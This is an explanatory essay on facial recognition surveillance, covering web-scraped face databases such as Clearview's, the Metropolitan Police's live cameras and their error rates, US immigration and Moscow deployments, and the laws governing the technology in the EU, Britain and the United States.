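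Tampa installed face-recognition cameras in a nightlife district in the summer of 2001 and stopped using them in 2003, having made no arrests with them. By then the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed the politics of surveillance, and Congress had told NIST to set accuracy standards for checking the identity of foreign visitors.

### How a face differs from a fingerprint

A fingerprint file covers only people who have had their fingers pressed onto a card or scanner. A burglar may accidentally leave a print, but the police have to search surface by surface to find and lift it. A camera can record thousands of faces an hour from across a street, and people need not stop or even know they are being recorded.

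Pictures of faces are also easier to get than fingerprints. Governments already hold portraits for passports and driving licences, and people post photographs of themselves and their friends online, often with names attached. Anyone with a program that copies web pages can therefore build a gallery of faces, whereas no private company could collect a whole country's fingerprints this way. Face recognition is also hard to avoid. People can escape some other kinds of tracking by leaving their phones at home or paying in cash, but few can cover their faces every day.

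### Faces gathered from the web

Clearview AI, an American company, copied photographs from social media and other websites and sold police forces a tool for searching them. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back similar faces with links to the pages they came from. The company had about three billion pictures when The New York Times revealed the scale of its collection in January 2020. It now claims more than 70 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation's researchers think that most of these are pictures the tool searches through, not training data.

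Regulators and courts in several countries have ruled on the company:

| Place | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2021 | Privacy commissioners found the collection unlawful |
| Italy, Greece and France | 2022 | A €20 million fine in each country |
| Illinois | 2022 | A settlement barred Clearview from selling its database to most private buyers in the United States, and to Illinois police for five years |
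| Britain | 2022 to 2025 | A £7.5 million fine, which one tribunal overturned in 2023 and a higher one sent back for reconsideration in 2025 |
| Netherlands | 2024 | A €30.5 million fine |
| United States | 2025 | A judge approved a settlement giving the people in a class action a 23% stake in the company |

These decisions have changed Clearview's business less than might be expected from the sums involved. The company has no office in the European Union and disputed that European law applied to it, so regulators there have struggled to collect the fines. The Illinois settlement had more practical effect because it closed most of the private market in the United States to Clearview, though police forces outside Illinois could still buy the service.

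Academic and corporate researchers had gathered faces in much the same way, but to train and test recognition systems. Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with ten million pictures of about 100,000 people. Its makers called these people celebrities, but some were journalists and critics of surveillance. Microsoft withdrew the set in 2019, after the Financial Times wrote about it. At about the same time, Duke University took down a set of footage from a campus, and Stanford University took down one from a café. The University of Washington later retired MegaFace, which used photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr.

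Withdrawing a dataset does not remove copies that others have already made. Deng and colleagues used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M as one of the training sets for ArcFace, and researchers kept training with that version after Microsoft deleted the original. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission went further, requiring the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures as well as the pictures themselves.

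### Live cameras in London

London's Metropolitan Police runs one of the best-documented live facial recognition systems. Officers park a van with cameras in a busy street and load a watchlist, usually of 17,000 to 19,000 people. The software compares each passing face with the list and alerts the officers when the similarity score reaches a threshold, normally 0.64. An officer then decides whether to stop the person. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not trigger an alert.

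The force publishes a log of every deployment, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). It prints no totals and a few rows do not add up, but the nearly 300 deployments between 6 January and 16 October come to about 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Here they are beside other British figures:

| Operation | Faces | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
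| Met, January to October 2026 | About 4.6 million | 17 | About 1,500 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | Not given | 173 |
| British Transport Police trial, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The Met usually states its accuracy as false alerts divided by faces scanned, which gave 0.0003% in the first of these periods. The share of alerts that are wrong matters more to someone an officer has just stopped, and in the 2026 log it is about one in 170. The log also has about 50 alerts that officers believed were correct but never confirmed. If all of those were wrong too, the share would be one in 43, still far below the 99% in the invented street example above.

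The strict threshold explains the difference. Checking 4.6 million faces against some 18,000 stored ones takes about 83 billion comparisons, so 17 false alerts mean roughly one false match in five billion comparisons. But the log does not record how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software in 2023, the system found 89% of the volunteers on the list at a slightly looser threshold of 0.60.

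About half of the alerts in 2026 led to an arrest. Some of the others correctly identified people on the watchlist whom the police want to check but not necessarily arrest, such as sex offenders under court orders. The Notting Hill Carnival in August produced 221 alerts and 129 arrests in two days, with one confirmed false alert.

Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reports that the transport police's trial produced one false positive and no arrests. False alerts were about as rare as in the Met's more successful deployments, so accuracy alone does not make the cameras useful. The watchlist must also contain people likely to pass by.

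Police use of live facial recognition is nevertheless growing. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the Metropolitan Police planned to put fixed cameras on lampposts and similar structures in Soho and the West End by the end of the year, following the Croydon pilot. The government has paid to triple the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales.

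### American immigration officers and Moscow's cameras

In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given officers a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs, including those taken at the border. According to internal documents, the gallery held about 200 million images, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep new photographs for 15 years. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit in January 2026 that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

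The government has published no error rates for this use. The gallery is so large that even a false match rate of one in a billion would return a wrong person for about 18% of the people who are not on file, if the comparisons are independent. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a wrong match could lead to the detention or deportation of an American citizen. Citizens entering the country may decline a face scan, and the border agency deletes their photographs after 12 hours. Non-citizens must be scanned, and the agency keeps their photographs for 75 years.

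Moscow has one of the largest city systems, with about 200,000 cameras, many of them linked to face recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the city's metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

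The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to private life and free expression. The judges objected especially to the use of live face recognition to find and arrest him. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, the year before, so the ruling had little effect there.

### The case for use

Police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. More than a quarter of the 962 people arrested in the year to September 2025 were involved in violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force gives the example of a convicted stalker banned by a court from hiding his internet history. Officers stopped him after an alert and found a private browser on his phone, and he received a 20-month sentence. At the 2025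 carnival, cameras picked out a man the courts had wanted for nearly ten years.

Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, says that live facial recognition cameras save officers' time and money, and that every alert goes to a trained officer before anyone acts on it. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, he writes that the question is now why the police "would choose not to" use the technology. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls it the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching.

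Supporters of face recognition point to its use in finding missing people. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and aid workers have used it for refugee children separated from their families. It also saves time for people who have agreed to it, for example at passport gates and in hospital admissions. About 131 million Americans use it every day, mostly to unlock phones and banking apps.

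The evidence that facial recognition reduces crime is weaker. The Met reported that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) repeats both figures. Neither figure compares Croydon with a similar district without cameras. Officers also stood nearby to act on the alerts, and extra police may deter crime with or without the software. Some of the offences could also have moved elsewhere.

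In a 2024 study, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that violent felonies and murders fell more in cities whose police had adopted face recognition. The comparison makes this stronger evidence, although those cities may also have been quicker to buy other equipment or change their methods. American police mostly used the software to search for suspects after a crime, not to scan streets.

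Opinion polls show both support and concern, so they do not settle the matter either. The Met says that 85% of Londoners support its use of the cameras. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the survey asked about finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts, and people at risk to themselves. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports polling in which most Londoners had concerns about errors, racial bias, privacy or surveillance. Many people probably support the cameras and also have concerns about them.

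### The objection that the systems make mistakes

Critics raise two objections that call for different remedies. The first is that the systems accuse innocent people, and some groups more than others, as happened in the American wrongful arrests and in Rite Aid's shops. Better software, stricter thresholds and better checks would largely solve this problem.

The remaining dispute in London is about who receives the few false alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Its significance depends on what proportion of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about 5% of the time, and if a third were, about 0.3% of the time. The Met's reassurance is weak because black people made up 13.5%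 of London's population in the 2021 census, and although the share is higher in some of the districts the police chose, it is seldom as high as half.

The software may not be the only cause, because a watchlist with many black men on it also gives black passers-by more chances of a false match. The laboratory's tests found no significant difference between groups at the thresholds the Met uses, but a test can easily miss a difference when false matches are this rare.

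Shaun Thompson's case shows an error that a better network may not remove. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Thompson, a black community worker, after the system matched him to a watchlist picture of his brother. They asked for proof of identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. Brothers can look very alike, so the remedy in such cases depends mostly on what officers do after an alert, and they should accept a bank card as enough to end the stop.

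### The objection that they work

The other objection, the loss of anonymity in public, would remain even if the systems never made a mistake. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, says live face recognition risks making London "feel like an open prison". A person in a crowd has usually been anonymous in practice, because nobody had time to identify everyone. Accurate face recognition could make it easy to record who attended a demonstration, visited a clinic or met a journalist, and such records would become more useful as accuracy improved.

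Errors used to be a partial safeguard, because searching an entire population would have produced too many false matches, but that protection is disappearing. At the rate implied by the Met's log, about one false match in five billion comparisons, cameras linked to a gallery of 50 million adults would return a wrong name for only about 1% of the people passing. This estimate is rough, because the system would also miss some people at that threshold and stored photographs vary in quality. But the main limit on whom London's cameras can identify is now the list that officers load into them.

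Supporters answer that the rules prevent this. The police put up signs, limit the watchlist and delete the data of people who do not match. These protections make the London system very different from Moscow's, but they govern how the equipment is used, and a later government could change them without installing new cameras.

People may also change their behaviour because they expect to be identified. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used live face recognition. Researchers have little data on whether people actually stay away. The Glukhin case is firmer evidence because the police did use the technology against a peaceful protester.

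### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned most live biometric identification by police in public places since 2 February 2025. A country may allow it by law for three purposes: to search for missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, or within 24 hours in an emergency.

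London's ordinary deployments would probably not qualify. The Act allows the police to use the cameras only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, while the Met looks for about 18,000 people at once, including some wanted for lesser offences.

The Act also bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted copying of pictures from the internet or CCTV, which closely matches Clearview's method. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but fines remain hard to collect from a company with no European office.

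The Act does not ban searches of recorded footage but treats them as high-risk. This brings duties of testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and the police must generally get approval from a court or independent authority within 48 hours. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including this one, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other safety laws.

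Shops and other private users mainly fall under EU data protection law, which generally requires explicit consent to identify people by their faces. Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for scanning customers to find people whom courts had barred from its shops.

### The law in Britain

Britain has no statute specifically on police face recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, within the limits of human rights, data protection and equality law, which judges have had to interpret.

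Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras had probably scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. The force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with his private life was not "in accordance with the law". The force had also failed to properly assess the effect on data protection, or to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges accepted that both uses were proportionate, so police forces could comply by writing better rules.

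The Met adopted a new live facial recognition policy in September 2024, and Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged it in court. Page calls their case the second major court challenge to the technology in England and Wales in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. The policy allows cameras at crime or missing-person hotspots, at major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Thompson and Carlo argued that the rules still let the police use cameras across much of London.

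On 21 April 2026, in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), two High Court judges unanimously rejected the claim. They found that the policy sets clear limits on who goes on the list and where the cameras go. They also found that "operational experience", one of the grounds for calling a place a hotspot, means the force's collective evidence, not an officer's hunch. They accepted that the cameras could discourage protest, but gave weight to the requirement that the police consider this before each deployment.

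The ruling is narrower than the Met's announcement of victory suggests. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, challenge the use of cameras at major events, or bring a claim under the equality duty, which had helped Bridges to win. The judges also said they were not deciding whether face recognition was a good policing tool. A better-documented claim about proportionality or race could still succeed.

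The government announced a new law on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and a single independent watchdog. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. Forces would have to follow a statutory code, and businesses would get a separate one. Developers would need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race.

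One proposed limit would let the police use the cameras only when they believed that wanted people could be in the area. With 18,000 names on the list, that is true of almost any busy street. All but two of the nearly 300 deployments in the Met's 2026 log produced at least one alert. The limit would rule out almost no deployments unless the law also capped the size of the list or restricted it to serious offences.

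William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics and cameras. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomes the plan but asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He also expects face recognition to spread to existing camera networks, drones and cameras worn by officers.

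Rights groups had sent the Home Office their own list of minimum protections in June, Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports. By mid-November the government had not introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced on 25 November that MPs would examine whether police technology, including live face recognition, delivers the promised benefits.

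### The law in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on face recognition. The strongest state law governing private companies is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, under which a company must get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint or face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that suggested names for people in photographs. It closed that system in 2021 and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. In 2024 Illinois limited each person to one payment per company, however many times the company had scanned them.

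Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and in 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion. The right of individuals to sue still matters because it does not depend on an official deciding to act. But the Illinois law does not apply to the state's police.

Cities and states have made their own rules for government use of face recognition. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large city to ban its own agencies from using it, and Boston followed in 2020. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Maine lets police request searches only through state or federal agencies, and only for serious crimes and a few other purposes. Montana generally requires a warrant. Maryland restricts searches to listed crimes and does not allow an arrest based on a match alone. Some legislatures have loosened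 their rules, including Virginia's, which replaced a near-total ban on local police use with a less strict law in 2022.

Local bans are also easy to get round. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. City and state rules do not bind federal agents, so an immigration officer with the Mobile Fortify app can scan a face on a street in Boston, where city police are banned from doing so.
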